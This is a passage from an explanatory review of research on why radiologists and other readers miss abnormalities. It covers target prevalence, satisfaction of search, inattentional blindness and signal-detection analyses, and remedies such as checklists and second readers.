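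A stricter criterion would produce this pattern, though perhaps not its full size. In the standard signal-detection model, a criterion strict enough to cut false alarms from 27 to 20 percent would raise misses only from 12 to about 17 percent. But the 20 percent figure is based on just ten false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 11 percent. In that case, the stricter criterion alone would raise misses to about 28 percent.

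The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since the radiologists should have tried harder when they believed the patients were real. But calling back a healthy woman has consequences only in the clinic, which gave radiologists a reason to call back fewer women there, whatever the prevalence. In the clinic, they also had the rest of the day's work to do. A cleaner comparison is nearly impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory study at 1 percent prevalence would need thousands of normal cases.

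Laboratory studies of radiologists have produced mixed results. Gur and colleagues found in 2003 that changing the prevalence did not change the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well readers separate diseased from normal cases across all criteria. A pure change in criterion would leave that area unchanged, so the result does not rule out a prevalence effect in radiology, though it is often cited as evidence against one. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings changed with prevalence, as they would if the criterion had shifted. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in the size of the shift.

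Rarity probably causes radiologists to miss some cancers they could have found. The clinical study is the only one of its kind, and because it included only 50 cancers, the true miss rate in the clinic could be anywhere from about 19 to 44 percent. The evidence doesn't justify attributing the whole 18-point gap to prevalence.

### Adding a nodule to a chest X-ray

A reader who finds one abnormality may then miss another in the same image. Radiologists named this *satisfaction of search* in the 1960s because they thought the reader felt satisfied after the first find and stopped looking. Many psychologists now prefer the term *subsequent search miss*, which doesn't assume a cause. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) report in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* that these misses may account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error.

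Counting missed second abnormalities can't establish that finding one abnormality makes readers miss another. Readers tend to find the easier abnormality first, so the second might have been just as hard to find on its own. Kevin Berbaum and colleagues solved this problem in 1990 by copying chest X-rays that already contained an abnormality and adding a simulated nodule to the copies. They compared how well radiologists detected the original abnormality with and without the nodule. They used nodules because they could simulate few other abnormalities realistically.

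In a later experiment of this type, *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (2015), 20 radiologists read 64 chest X-rays twice, once with the nodule and once without. Half of the X-rays contained another abnormality. The researchers counted false alarms on the other half to tell whether the nodule had changed the radiologists' accuracy or only their willingness to report abnormalities.

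Why radiologists miss other abnormalities when a nodule is present seems to depend on the imaging technology. According to Adamo and colleagues, in early studies with film, adding a nodule mostly made radiologists miss more of the original abnormalities without changing their false alarms, so their sensitivity fell. In later studies with digital X-rays, they missed more but also raised fewer false alarms. This suggests that they adopted a stricter criterion, becoming more reluctant to report anything else once a nodule was present, much as people do when targets are rare. Nobody knows why the effect changed between the earlier and later studies.

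A weakness of the method is that it doesn't check whether the radiologist found the nodule first. An added nodule could in principle make other abnormalities harder to find even if the radiologist didn't find it.

### Stopping early

In 1991, Berbaum and colleagues timed radiologists to test the original explanation, that they miss abnormalities because they stop searching early. The radiologists missed more of the other abnormalities when an X-ray also contained a nodule, but they spent just as long on the X-ray. Many researchers concluded that stopping early was not the cause.

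Total reading time is a poor measure of searching, though, because a radiologist who finds a nodule spends some of that time examining and reporting it. Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues (2012), in *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography*, repeated the test with CT scans, which let them time groups of slices separately. Radiologists spent 9 seconds longer on the slices where a nodule had been added but 12 seconds less on the other slices, so the total hardly changed. Most of these readers were still in training, so experienced radiologists might behave differently.

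In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured search time more directly. They blended faint faces into photographs of forests, which, like dense mammograms, are full of confusing edges. Each photograph had three versions, one with an easy-to-find face and a hard-to-find face, one with only the easy face and one with only the hard face, and no participant saw more than one version. They tested 60 people with no training in radiology and 18 radiologists, who had an average of 30 seconds per picture.

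The untrained participants found 58 percent of the hard faces when these appeared alone but 48 percent when an easy face was also present. The radiologists found 69 and 50 percent. Untrained participants who missed a lone hard face searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up, compared with 12.8 seconds when they found an easy face and missed the hard one. The radiologists also stopped sooner after finding an easy face. Untrained participants who searched longer after a first find tended to lose fewer hard faces, but the correlation was modest (0.32).

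Stopping sooner after finding an easy face made sense in this experiment, because a third of the pictures with an easy face also contained a hard one, compared with half of the pictures without an easy face. Stothart and Brockmole likewise found that people searched longer after a first find if they expected a second target. Satisfaction of search may be partly a prevalence effect, since second abnormalities are rarer than first ones.

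### What a first find does to the rest of the search

Eye-tracking studies of X-rays show that stopping the search early is not the only reason radiologists miss second findings. In a 1995 study by Samuel and colleagues, radiologists had looked at about 90 percent of the abnormalities they missed. Adding a nodule increased the number of abnormalities they looked at too briefly to recognise. In a 1998 experiment by Berbaum and colleagues, adding a nodule did not reduce the time radiologists spent looking at the original abnormality. More searching would have done little to help radiologists recognise an abnormality they had already looked at and missed.

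By contrast, Adamo and colleagues report that in laboratory searches for Ts among Ls, people never looked at about half of the second targets they missed. Radiologists know where abnormalities usually occur, so they may look in the right place more often. Abnormalities are also harder to recognise than letters, so looking in the right place helps less.

One explanation for why readers look at a second finding but miss it is that the first changes their attentional set, meaning what they are ready to notice. After finding a nodule, a reader may be more likely to notice another nodule and less likely to notice a broken rib. The best evidence comes from simulated baggage screening with nearly 100 different targets. People missed fewer second targets when these were identical to the first, had the same colour or belonged to the same category, such as a gun and bullets. But they still missed some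 identical second targets, which a changed attentional set can't explain.

The other explanation is that the first find uses up attention or memory that the reader needs for the rest of the search. Cain and Mitroff found that people missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared after they found it, perhaps because they no longer had to keep track of it. Adamo and colleagues describe experiments in which people were especially likely to miss a second target if they looked at it between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the first. This resembles the *attentional blink*, a brief period after recognising one item when people often fail to recognise another. Clutter around a second target made people miss it more often, but the same clutter had no effect on a target that appeared alone.

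The evidence for limited capacity comes almost entirely from letters and other simple displays. A half-second lapse could explain a miss when two targets are close together, but a radiologist spends much longer than that measuring and describing a nodule before moving on. Adamo and colleagues suggest that people hold the first target in memory as a template for further searching, which takes up capacity and biases the search towards similar targets. They acknowledge that this theory is largely untested.

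The importance of each cause probably depends on the type of image. Failure to recognise an abnormality seems to matter most on a single X-ray, where radiologists look at nearly all the abnormalities they miss. Stopping the search early is a more plausible cause on CT, because readers leave much of the scan unsearched anyway and a first finding leaves less time for the remaining slices. Hollingworth and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for stopping early, but their task, searching for faces in a forest under time pressure, differs from reading a scan.

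### A nodule, a tumour and a forgotten wire

Suppose a radiologist searches a chest scan for lung nodules. The scan shows a nodule, a rare tumour between the lungs and a guidewire left in a vein. She reports only the nodule.

Suppose a radiologist finds a nodule on a scan but misses a rare tumour. She knows that such tumours exist and would report one if she recognised it, so the miss is not inattentional blindness in the strict sense. If she missed it because she sees such a tumour only once in several years, she should be more likely to find it in a batch of scans where half the patients have one. If the nodule caused the miss, she should be more likely to find the tumour in a copy of the scan without the nodule. Both causes could contribute to the same miss.

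If it never occurred to her that a wire might be there, she could miss it even in a scan with no nodule, because she is busy looking for nodules. Finding a nodule first did not seem to be why the radiologists missed the gorilla. If she routinely checks for wires and tubes, however, the forgotten wire is a rare target like the tumour, and missing it would not be inattentional blindness, because she knew one might be there.

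Different people may also be prone to different errors. Cognitive tests hardly predict who will notice something truly unexpected. But Hults and colleagues cite research in which people with poorer vigilance missed more second targets, and less conscientious baggage screeners missed more targets.

These causes can also combine. After finding the nodule, the radiologist may spend less time on the remaining slices, including those that show the wire. She may be looking for more small, round spots, which a long, thin wire does not resemble. Because a forgotten wire is so unlikely, she would need strong evidence to recognise it even if she looked at it. If she noticed the wire on a copy of the scan without the nodule, that would suggest finding the nodule had contributed to the miss, but not expecting a wire might have contributed too.

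## Whether a missed finding was unseen, forgotten or left unreported

A radiologist whose report leaves out a guidewire may never have perceived the wire. She may also have perceived it but forgotten it before finishing the report, or left it out because she wasn't sure what it was or didn't think it mattered. The report would look the same in each case, and she could answer "no" in each case if someone later asked whether she had noticed anything unusual.

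According to *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, the consensus view is that people who say they didn't see an unexpected object had no awareness of it. Jeremy Wolfe, one of the researchers who put the gorilla in the lung scan, proposed an alternative in 1999 called *inattentional amnesia*, in which people consciously see objects they aren't attending to but don't store them in a form they can report later. Researchers who study driving have a similar "saw but forgot" explanation for some crashes at junctions, in which the driver sees an approaching motorcycle but loses it from short-term memory before pulling out.

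### Testing for forgetting

An experimenter could rule out forgetting by asking about the object the moment it appears, but people who know the question is coming will watch for the object. Rensink (2025), in *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, avoided this problem by measuring whether the object influenced people's attention. Observers tracked several items on a screen, and in half of 300 trials another item, such as an arrow, briefly appeared among them as a cue. Rensink reasoned that a cue people saw and then forgot should work just as well as one they reported seeing.

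Rensink tested 30 observers in each condition and concluded that the misses were mostly failures of perception, not memory. He also reports that the visual system was slower to pick out the parts of a figure when people had no conscious experience of it. These results come from a conference abstract that gives no effect sizes. The items appeared so often that people must have expected them, but they still missed some. Rensink thinks this suggests that the blindness comes from inattention rather than surprise.

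A radiologist probably has less opportunity to forget than a driver, because the scan stays available until she finishes her report. She could still notice something while following a nodule through the slices, intend to come back to it, and forget. The gorilla experiment can't exclude forgetting either, because the radiologists answered questions about the gorilla only after they had finished reading the scan.

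### Asking people to guess what they missed

Makaela Nartker, Chaz Firestone, Howard Egeth and Ian Phillips looked for evidence that people see more than they report. Their 2025 study consists of five online experiments with over 25,000 participants, about 19,000 of whom remained after exclusions. Each person had one critical trial.

In the first experiment, 374 people did a version of Mack and Rock's cross task. On the critical trial, a vertical red line appeared with the cross for a fifth of a second, near the left or right edge of the display. Afterwards, 28.6 percent said they had not noticed anything unusual. The researchers then told everyone there had been a red line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had denied noticing the line, 63.6 percent chose the correct side (95 percent confidence interval 54 to 73 percent), compared with the 50 percent expected if they had perceived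 nothing.

The other experiments varied the object and the follow-up questions. In the last two, people counted how often moving squares bounced off the edges of a box, and the extra shape stayed on the screen for five seconds.

| Experiment | Unexpected object | People who denied noticing it | Correct guesses among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Red line | 107 of 374 (29%) | Side 64% |
| Second | Red or blue line | 234 of 844 (28%) | Colour 59% |
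| Third | Red line | 1,634 of 5,296 (31%) | Side 56% |
| Fourth | Black or white shape | 560 of 977 (57%) | Colour 65%, shape 54%, side 52% |
| Fifth | Orange or green shape | 2,339 of 8,069 (29%) | Colour 52%, shape 55%, side 51% |

The 65 percent for colour in the fourth experiment is misleading. Participants tracked either black or white squares. They missed 87 percent of the extra shapes in the other colour but only 29 percent of those in the colour they were tracking. Most people who missed the shape had therefore been shown one in the other colour. Someone who had seen nothing could reason that she would have noticed a shape in the colour she was tracking, guess the other colour, and usually be right.

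Nartker and colleagues removed this clue in the fifth experiment by having everyone track white squares and making the extra shape orange or green. Correct guesses about colour fell to 52.5 percent, which is barely better than chance but, with 2,339 people, probably not luck. Guesses about which side the shape was on were no better than chance in either experiment with moving objects.

### What pooled answers can show

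Because each person answers each question only once, Nartker and colleagues pooled the answers and treated them as coming from one "super subject". The pooled result shows that the group retained some information about the object, but it doesn't show how that information was spread among its members. In the first experiment, 63.6 percent of guesses were correct. That would happen if 27 percent of the people knew the side and the rest guessed at random, or if everyone had faint evidence that made a correct guess slightly more likely.

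A single answer doesn't show whether the person saw the line. Someone who saw nothing had an even chance of guessing the correct side, and someone who chose the wrong side might have noticed another feature of the line or pressed the wrong button.

In the third experiment, people also rated how confident they were that they hadn't noticed anything. Of the 829 who gave one of the two lower ratings, 60 percent chose the correct side, compared with 51 percent of the 805 who gave one of the two higher ratings. Nearly all the correct guesses beyond chance therefore came from the less confident group, and there is little evidence that the more confident group had perceived the line.

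Nartker and colleagues note an exception. The 204 people most confident that they had seen nothing did better than chance on the researchers' measure of sensitivity, and 56 percent of them chose the correct side. If people who are certain they saw nothing can still locate the stimulus, even a confident denial is poor evidence of blindness. But only 49 percent of the 601 people one step less confident chose the correct side, so the pattern is irregular.

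### How strict people are about saying yes

To measure how strict people's criterion was, Nartker and colleagues included *absent trials* in three of the experiments: some people saw no extra object but answered the same question about noticing. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such decisions, then gives separate values for sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

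c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the hit rate, the share of people who say yes when the object is there, and FA is the false-alarm rate, the share who say yes when it isn't. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and smaller shares give negative values. d′ is 0 if people say yes equally often with and without the object. A c of 0 means they favour neither answer, and a positive c means they lean towards no.

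In the fifth experiment, H was 0.71 and FA was 0.073. The corresponding z values are 0.55 and −1.45, so d′ is about 2.0 and c is −½(0.55 − 1.45), or 0.45. People leaned towards saying no, as they did in the other two experiments with absent trials, where c was 0.31 and 0.85.

By the same formulas, if the criterion were neutral (c = 0) and d′ stayed at 2.0, the z values would be 1 and −1, giving a hit rate of 84 percent and a false-alarm rate of 16 percent. Misses would fall from 29 to 16 percent, but more than twice as many people would report an object that wasn't there. On this model, the strict criterion accounts for a little under half of the misses.

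These calculations assume that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width whether or not the object is present. Nartker and colleagues tried unequal widths and found that c hardly changed. The pooled analysis also assumes that thousands of people share one criterion. If their criteria differed, the analysis would tend to underestimate how well they could tell the colours and shapes apart.

### What the reviewers disputed

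In comments published by *eLife*, one reviewer of *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* thought the study showed only that a yes-or-no question slightly overstates inattentional blindness. In the first experiment, 39 of the people who denied noticing the line chose the wrong side, so about 39 others presumably chose the right side by luck. The remaining 29 who chose the right side may have known it. Counting them as noticers would reduce the miss rate from 28.6 to 20.9 percent. The reviewer calculated corrections of about one to eight percentage points for the other experiments.

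Nartker and colleagues object that the reviewer's arithmetic divides people into those who saw the line and those who didn't. They think awareness comes in degrees, and that inattention reduces it but doesn't eliminate it. If so, there is no correct count of people who were blind to the line, and researchers should instead measure how sensitive people were to it. That position is reasonable, but the arithmetic is still useful for judging the size of the effect. Even in the first experiment, most of the people who denied noticing the line showed no sign of knowing where it was.

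The same reviewer suspected that some of the most confident people had misread the rating scale. Eighteen of the 204 said they were highly confident that they had noticed nothing, then highly confident about which side the line was on, and fourteen of them named the correct side. Nartker and colleagues reply that these answers are consistent, because someone can be sure there was nothing there and also sure that, if there was something, it was on the left. They also found little sign that people who reported the line had misread the scale.

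They say the better-than-chance result survives without these 18 people. But a simple count gives 101 correct answers out of the remaining 186, or 54 percent, which guessing could easily produce. The evidence that people perceive objects they confidently deny noticing is therefore weak.

The reviewer also criticised the lack of trials in which people gave the object their full attention. Nartker and colleagues answer that they wanted to avoid the usual practice of using such trials to exclude anyone who still misses the object. But as the reviewer pointed out, researchers can run the trials without excluding anyone. Without them, it is harder to say how many misses were due to inattention, especially since people used their own screens at home. Their absence does not undermine the finding that people who denied noticing an object could guess its features better than chance.

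Another reviewer, the psychologist Michael Cohen, argued that the criticism of earlier research was unfair. He listed 18 papers in which researchers had asked more than a single yes-or-no question, including the basketball and lung-scan experiments. Nartker and colleagues replied that most of these extra questions also call for a yes or no, so a strict criterion affects them too. People may also be reluctant to take back their first answer, which could explain why only one observer in the basketball experiment did so. In some of the listed studies, the extra questions increased the number of people counted as blind, because anyone who said yes also had to describe the object.

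Correct guesses don't prove that people were conscious of the object. Both reviewers suggested that the object might have influenced the guesses unconsciously, as happens in *blindsight*, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain can respond to things they say they can't see. Nartker and colleagues prefer to think that people were dimly aware of the object, but they call this claim tentative and secondary. People may also have forgotten some of what they saw, but they hadn't forgotten everything, since as a group they could still report some features when asked.

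### What carries over to radiologists

No published study of whether expert readers notice something unexpected seems to have included absent trials, in which the unexpected item is missing. In the lung-scan experiment, Drew and colleagues asked the radiologists whether the last trial seemed different, whether they had noticed anything unusual, and whether they had seen a gorilla. All three are yes-or-no questions, and without absent trials the experiment can't show how sure the radiologists had to be before answering yes.

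Cohen asked whether Nartker and colleagues would claim that a radiologist had seen the gorilla if she could guess which lung it was in. They answered that she might have seen it only as a smudge. One of them, who is familiar with the images, added that the gorilla is rather hard to see even if you know which slice to look at, although most of Drew and colleagues' control observers found it when they knew to look. A radiologist who saw a dark patch beside a nodule and took it for a flaw in the image could honestly say that she hadn't seen a gorilla. The psychologist Daniel Simons has called this *inattentional agnosia*, in which a person has some awareness of the object but doesn't take in what makes it new or noteworthy.

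Radiologists, unlike people watching squares on a screen, may also recognise an anomaly but leave it unreported because they judge that it lies outside the task. A few of those who reported the breast cancer had first answered no to a more general question about the scan, as we would expect if they had seen the cancer and set it aside. But the later question named breast cancer, so they might have been guessing. The researchers could have tested this by asking the same questions of other radiologists whose last scan contained no cancer. The share who said yes would show how often the question alone produces that answer.

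In ordinary practice, radiologists may also see a finding and not report it. Hults and colleagues cite a study in which only about a quarter of radiology reports mentioned an extra rib on a CT scan taken for another purpose. An extra rib is a common variation and usually harmless, so some of the other readers may have seen it and left it out.

A study of radiologists modelled on the 2025 experiments would need many participants. Researchers would show some of them a scan with an unexpected object and others a scan without one, ask everyone whether they had noticed anything, and then have them guess which lung the object was in. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first experiment, they would need about 100 radiologists who had denied noticing the object, compared with the 20 that Drew and colleagues had. For the same chance of detecting an effect as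 small as the one for shape in the fifth experiment, they would need nearly 1,000.

### What a test of inattentional blindness requires

Whether a person perceived the object is a separate question from why she missed it. Hults and colleagues address the second question with three requirements for inattentional blindness: the object must be entirely unexpected, the primary task must not require detecting it, and the study must measure noticing directly.

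Hults and colleagues applied these requirements to 14 medical papers published before late 2022. Five were about radiology, four about surgeons using augmented-reality displays, and five about other settings, such as patient monitoring and videos of operations. All 14 had at least one fault that made it uncertain whether the misses were inattentional blindness.

The most common fault, found in ten of the 14 papers, was including several unexpected objects or events without giving separate results for the first one that participants noticed. A participant who has noticed one unexpected object may start looking for others, which makes her more likely to notice the second than if it had appeared alone.

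Having several objects also raises the chance of noticing at least one. If half of all surgeons would notice a stray screw on its own, half would notice a guidewire on its own, and the two chances are independent, then 75 percent would notice at least one when both are present. In one of the surgical experiments, 7 of the 17 people using an ordinary display noticed a screw and 7 noticed a misplaced nerve, but 12 noticed at least one. None of the experiment's figures shows how often people would notice a single unexpected object.

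The scan in the breast-cancer experiment showed abnormal lymph nodes as well as a breast mass. A radiologist who spotted the nodes first may have looked harder for other signs of disease and so found the mass. Or she may have stopped looking, as readers sometimes do after a first find. The 66 percent miss rate could therefore be too low or too high as an estimate for a scan showing only the mass.

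Published figures sometimes allow a partial correction. The chiropractic students who were shown three gorillas in a series of X-rays all watched the same projected sequence, so the same gorilla came first for everyone. Hults and colleagues could work out that the miss rate for that gorilla was either 90 or 80 percent, depending on which of the three it was.

Almost all the papers also left it unclear what counted as noticing, and three of them didn't report how many people noticed the unexpected object. In one study, neurosurgeons watched a video of an operation and then had to say how many swabs remained in the wound. A surgeon could guess a number without having noticed any swabs, or notice them and forget how many there were. Another study counted nursing students as having noticed a patient's abnormal vital signs if they looked at them, although people often fail to notice things they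 look straight at.

In other studies, participants had some reason to expect the object. The chiropractic students had a questionnaire in front of them, and its last question named the lung-scan gorilla study. The anaesthesia doctors were asked in their survey to point out remarkable findings, so reporting any abnormality in the X-ray was part of their task.

Even a study that met all three requirements might not show whether people had perceived the object. The 2025 experiments show that some people answer no to a direct question despite having partial information, yet Hults and colleagues accept such a question as a measure of noticing. Researchers would need to add trials without the object and a forced guess to separate blindness from a strict criterion for answering yes.

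The first requirement also conflicts with Rensink's approach. He gave each observer hundreds of trials, which made the object predictable but let him compare the trials on which a person reported it with those on which the same person didn't. Hults and colleagues would call his misses failures of *divided attention*, in which people spread their attention over several things they know may matter. They suspect these failures have a different cause from inattentional blindness, whereas Rensink thinks lack of attention is enough to explain both.

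### Why the cause matters

The cause of a miss makes no difference to the patient, but Hults and colleagues argue that hospitals need to know it to decide what to change. If doctors miss findings because they don't expect them, the researchers suggest that someone with a different task or different expectations also review the case.

Their argument is strongest where the alternatives call for different remedies. A radiologist who saw an extra rib and thought it irrelevant doesn't need help finding it, but does need to be told if the hospital wants such findings in the report. One who noticed something and forgot it might benefit from marking it on the image straight away, but marking wouldn't help with a finding she never perceived. Encouraging readers to report whatever they half noticed could recover some findings they now withhold, but it would also produce more false alarms and unnecessary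 tests.

The difference between an unexpected finding and one that a reader knew might be there matters less often in practice. A second reader with a different question in mind could catch either. Hults and colleagues say that divided attention may be the more common reason for missing incidental findings, since doctors generally know to watch for them.

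## Missed findings in clinical practice and the remedies tested

The guidewire case that Hults and colleagues cite comes from a 2005 report by Lum and colleagues. The patient's doctors had left the wire behind after inserting a catheter at the groin. The radiologists, emergency physicians and intensive-care doctors who missed it presumably each had some other question about the patient, and few doctors would think to look in the chest for a wire inserted at the groin.

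Other hospitals have made the same mistake. *Guide wire misadventure*, a case report, cites a search of an American patient-safety database that found 77 reports of guidewire problems between January 2017 and March 2021. In 51 of them, the whole wire had stayed in the patient. The true rate is unknown, partly because a hospital can report a retained wire only after someone notices it.

Some objects go unnoticed for much longer. Hults and colleagues mention a 15-centimetre piece of catheter that stayed in a patient for 12 years, despite X-rays and CT scans that could have revealed it. AHRQ, the US government's agency for health-care quality, describes a patient in whom surgeons left a 12-centimetre rubber snare. Over many months he had seven chest X-rays, at least eight clinic visits and dialysis three times a week, but doctors found the snare only after he fell ill.

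Doctors can also see an object on an image and mistake it for something else. *Retained Guidewire Following Bedside Femoral Venous Catheterization* (Chong and Lee, 2026) describes a 62-year-old man who received a dialysis catheter after heart surgery. X-rays taken within hours showed a guidewire moving from the large vein in his abdomen up to a vein in his neck, but his doctors at first took the wire for an imaging artefact. If the case report had said only that they missed the wire, the error would have looked like inattentional blindness.

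### How many findings go unreported

Kim and Mansfield (2014), in *Fool me twice*, reviewed cases in which a radiologist's error had delayed the diagnosis. A single case could contain several errors. About 42 percent of the errors were "underreading", meaning that the radiologist missed the finding outright, and 82 percent of the cases included at least one such miss. Radiologists often repeated a mistake from one examination to the next.

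Radiopaedia's *Errors in diagnostic radiology* calls Kim and Mansfield's classification the most widely accepted. That classification has separate categories for findings that a radiologist identified but attributed to the wrong cause, which is roughly what happened to the wire mistaken for an artefact. Since every case in the review involved an error, the 42 percent is a share of errors, not the rate at which radiologists miss findings.

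A study by Garg and colleagues comes closer to measuring a miss rate. They used MRI scans of 60 patients with brain haemorrhages who were known to have a particular kind of lesion. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients (35 percent), including six who had more than one. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in 55.5 patients on average, and found none in the other 7.5 percent. Because all 60 patients had lesions, these figures can't show how many false alarms the targeted search would produce.

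Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning model for automatic detection of incidental adrenal abnormalities*, estimated how often radiology reports mention these abnormalities. Low-dose chest CT scans usually include the adrenal glands, which sit above the kidneys. Two specialists examined the glands on scans from two hospitals, and the researchers compared their conclusions with the original reports. The reports mentioned 41 percent of the 78 abnormal glands at one hospital and 10 percent of the 138 at the other. No report described a normal gland as abnormal.

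As Wang and colleagues point out, radiologists may have deliberately left out some abnormalities they considered insignificant. This explanation is more plausible for a slightly enlarged gland than for a mass. At the second hospital, 77 of the 138 abnormal glands contained an adenoma (a benign tumour) or another mass or nodule. Radiologists reported only about 14 abnormal glands in all, so they left out at least 63 of these 77. Most adrenal masses are harmless, but up to 7 percent may be cancerous or produce excess hormones.

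Radiologists at the University Hospital Zurich reported incidental findings on 94 of 683 chest CT scans ordered because of COVID-19, according to Marty, Kerber and colleagues (2025) in *Clinical Relevance and Follow-Up of Incidental CT Imaging Findings for COVID-19 Diagnosis*. They reported them on about 18 percent of scans without signs of COVID pneumonia and 11 percent of the rest. This comparison is a rough version of the check that Wolfe and colleagues suggested for their laboratory task, which was whether radiologists report incidental findings just as often when the scan shows the disease they were asked about. These figures don't measure how many findings the radiologists missed.

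Satisfaction of search could explain the gap, but so could pneumonia hiding other abnormalities. More than half of the scans were follow-ups, and a radiologist may not mention an old finding again.

Doctors don't always act on the findings that radiologists report. Marty and colleagues say doctors ignored the recommended follow-up for 45 of the 94 findings. The true number may be lower, because the radiologists had advised no further evaluation for 25 of them.

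### Judging a miss in hindsight

These figures don't show why a radiologist left out a finding. A report doesn't record what she expected or noticed, so it can't establish inattentional blindness. Garg and colleagues use "inattentional blindness" in the title of their paper, but neuroradiologists know such lesions occur, and finding them is part of a routine reading.

Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues (2026), in *Why we still miss breast cancers*, report that nearly half of all missed breast cancers are visible in retrospect on earlier images. They classify these as true perceptual errors, but a cancer visible in retrospect can also have been seen at the time and misjudged, as happened in one of their own cases. In 2015, a radiologist saw specks of calcium on a 43-year-old woman's mammogram and judged them benign. Five years later, another radiologist found them suspicious, and a biopsy revealed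 an early cancer confined to the milk ducts.

Another of their cases shows how much more a later reviewer knows than the first reader. A 48-year-old woman had a lump in her right breast, and a mammogram showed a mass there. A CT scan to check how far the cancer had spread then revealed a second mass, in her left breast. When radiologists went back to the mammogram, now knowing which breast to examine and roughly where to look, they found a suspicious area on the left that they had overlooked.

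Reviewers who see only the cancers also tend to overestimate how clear the warning signs were. Chotai and colleagues say that a new or growing asymmetry between the breasts on a mammogram has about a 27 percent chance of being cancer. In a file of missed cancers, every woman with an asymmetry has cancer, but the radiologist who first read the image was looking at a sign that is harmless in nearly three out of four women.

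Missed breast cancers are a leading cause of legal claims against radiologists. According to AHRQ's commentary on the rubber snare, the law treats objects left behind in surgery under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), meaning that the event is itself evidence of negligence. That inference is reasonable for the surgical team, since a snare can't end up inside a patient unless somebody makes a mistake. It is less reasonable for the people who read the X-rays, because competent readers can miss a large object in plain view.

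In the University of Utah's account of the breast-mass experiment, Williams says that many radiologists who took part seemed surprised to learn they had missed something. An expert witness asked whether a scan shows a breast mass is in much the same position as the radiologists who had a list of possible findings, and only one of them missed the mass.

A fairer review would mix the disputed image with others and show them to radiologists who don't know the outcome. The proportion of cancers in the mix would also have to be realistic. If half the patients had cancer, the reviewers would probably find a larger share of the cancers than they would in a screening clinic, which would make the original miss look less excusable than it was.

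### Asking readers to look for more

A hospital could ask radiologists to look for more than the clinical question requires. People tend to notice what they are looking for, so a wider instruction should help them notice more. Hults and colleagues describe a case in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists, asked to rule out a melanoma, missed signs that a metal object was poisoning the eye with iron. The melanoma question may have kept them from considering anything else.

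The best evidence for changing the instruction comes from studies that named the right abnormality, as Garg and colleagues did. A hospital can't name a finding that nobody suspects, so it can only ask readers to report anything abnormal. The radiologists who read abdominal scans had roughly that instruction and still found only 44 percent of the abnormalities. None of these studies compared groups given narrow and general instructions for the same scans, so the benefit of a general instruction remains unmeasured.

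Nartker and colleagues cite a review in which 24 percent of a mixed collection of radiology cases had at least one incidental finding. If radiologists reported all of these findings, many patients would face further tests for something harmless.

### Reminders, separate questions and checklists

Nartker and colleagues tested three remedies they hoped hospitals could adopt, using mixed hybrid search, the laboratory task with memorised pictures and categories. The first, an occasional reminder with a red box, left the miss rate for category members at about 30 percent. The data were about five times as likely if the reminders had no effect as if they had one.

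In the next experiment, twelve people said whether each display contained any of the specific pictures and then, with the display still on the screen, whether it contained a member of any of the categories. They missed 7 percent of the pictures and 35 percent of the category members, so the separate question about categories didn't help.

The response times suggest why. People took a little over two seconds to answer the first question and about one second for the second. When they correctly reported a category member, the number of objects on the screen barely affected how quickly they gave their second answer, so they had probably found it while looking for the pictures. If they hadn't found one by then, they searched again only briefly.

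The last experiment used a full checklist. All six targets appeared beside the display, and people had to click "yes" or "no" for each. The eleven people in the analysis missed about 18 percent of the category members.

Category members were also more common in this experiment, appearing in 18 percent of the displays compared with 10 percent in the other two experiments, and people find more targets when targets are more common. However, when Wolfe and colleagues ran the task without a checklist in 2017, people missed 23 percent of the category members even when these were as common as the specific pictures. This suggests that the checklist itself helped, but we can't tell how much from this comparison because the experiments tested different people.

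The checklist also slowed people down, and they took about 8.5 seconds per display, compared with just over three when they answered two questions. Some of the extra time went on moving the mouse and clicking. Nartker and colleagues point out that how much the delay matters in a clinic depends on whether a checklist adds a few seconds to each case or multiplies the reading time. Five extra seconds on a three-minute scan would hardly matter, but doubling or tripling the time would probably be unacceptable.

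A real checklist would also be longer. People took about 0.87 seconds per item on the laboratory list, so 50 possible findings would take about 43 seconds, even if checking for an abnormality were as quick as checking for a hat. Nartker and colleagues expect clinicians to rebel against having to answer a question about every possible incidental finding. The experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms in radiology, because hats and cars are easy to recognise once someone looks at them, whereas a radiologist who has to say yes or no to "adrenal mass" may start to see doubtful ones.

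Chotai and colleagues recommend checklists and *structured reports*, which divide the report into fixed headings. They also advise radiologists to search the whole image again after examining the first abnormality. This advice comes from an educational review, not from trial results. The laboratory results suggest that the design of the form matters. A report with a single heading for "other findings" is more like the two-question experiment, which failed, than the full checklist.

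Some clinicians told Nartker and colleagues that they like to look at an image before reading why another doctor ordered it. In principle, this could stop the clinical question from narrowing their first search. Nartker and colleagues suggest testing this in the laboratory by asking people about the categories before telling them which picture to look for.

### A second reader

Hults and colleagues recommend a second reader with a different task, who will probably attend to different parts of the image than the first reader. Even a second reader with the same task may find things the first missed by chance.

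In the study by Garg and colleagues, the targeted readers missed lesions in only 4.5 patients on average. Even if all of these were among the 21 patients whose lesions the routine reading had missed, a targeted second reading would have caught an average of 16.5 of the 21. But the second reader would have to know which lesion to look for, and hospitals can't supply such a reader for every possible abnormality.

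Giving readers different tasks may not be enough to prevent missed findings. The doctors who missed the guidewire probably looked at the images for different reasons, but none of them was looking for a wire.

Chotai and colleagues describe two breast cancers that the first reader missed and the second reported. One was a slight distortion visible in only one of the two standard views, and the other lay near the edge of the image. Both readers had the same task, so these cases support double reading in general but not giving the second reader a different task. Two successful cases also can't show how often a second reader helps or how many healthy women a second reader recalls.

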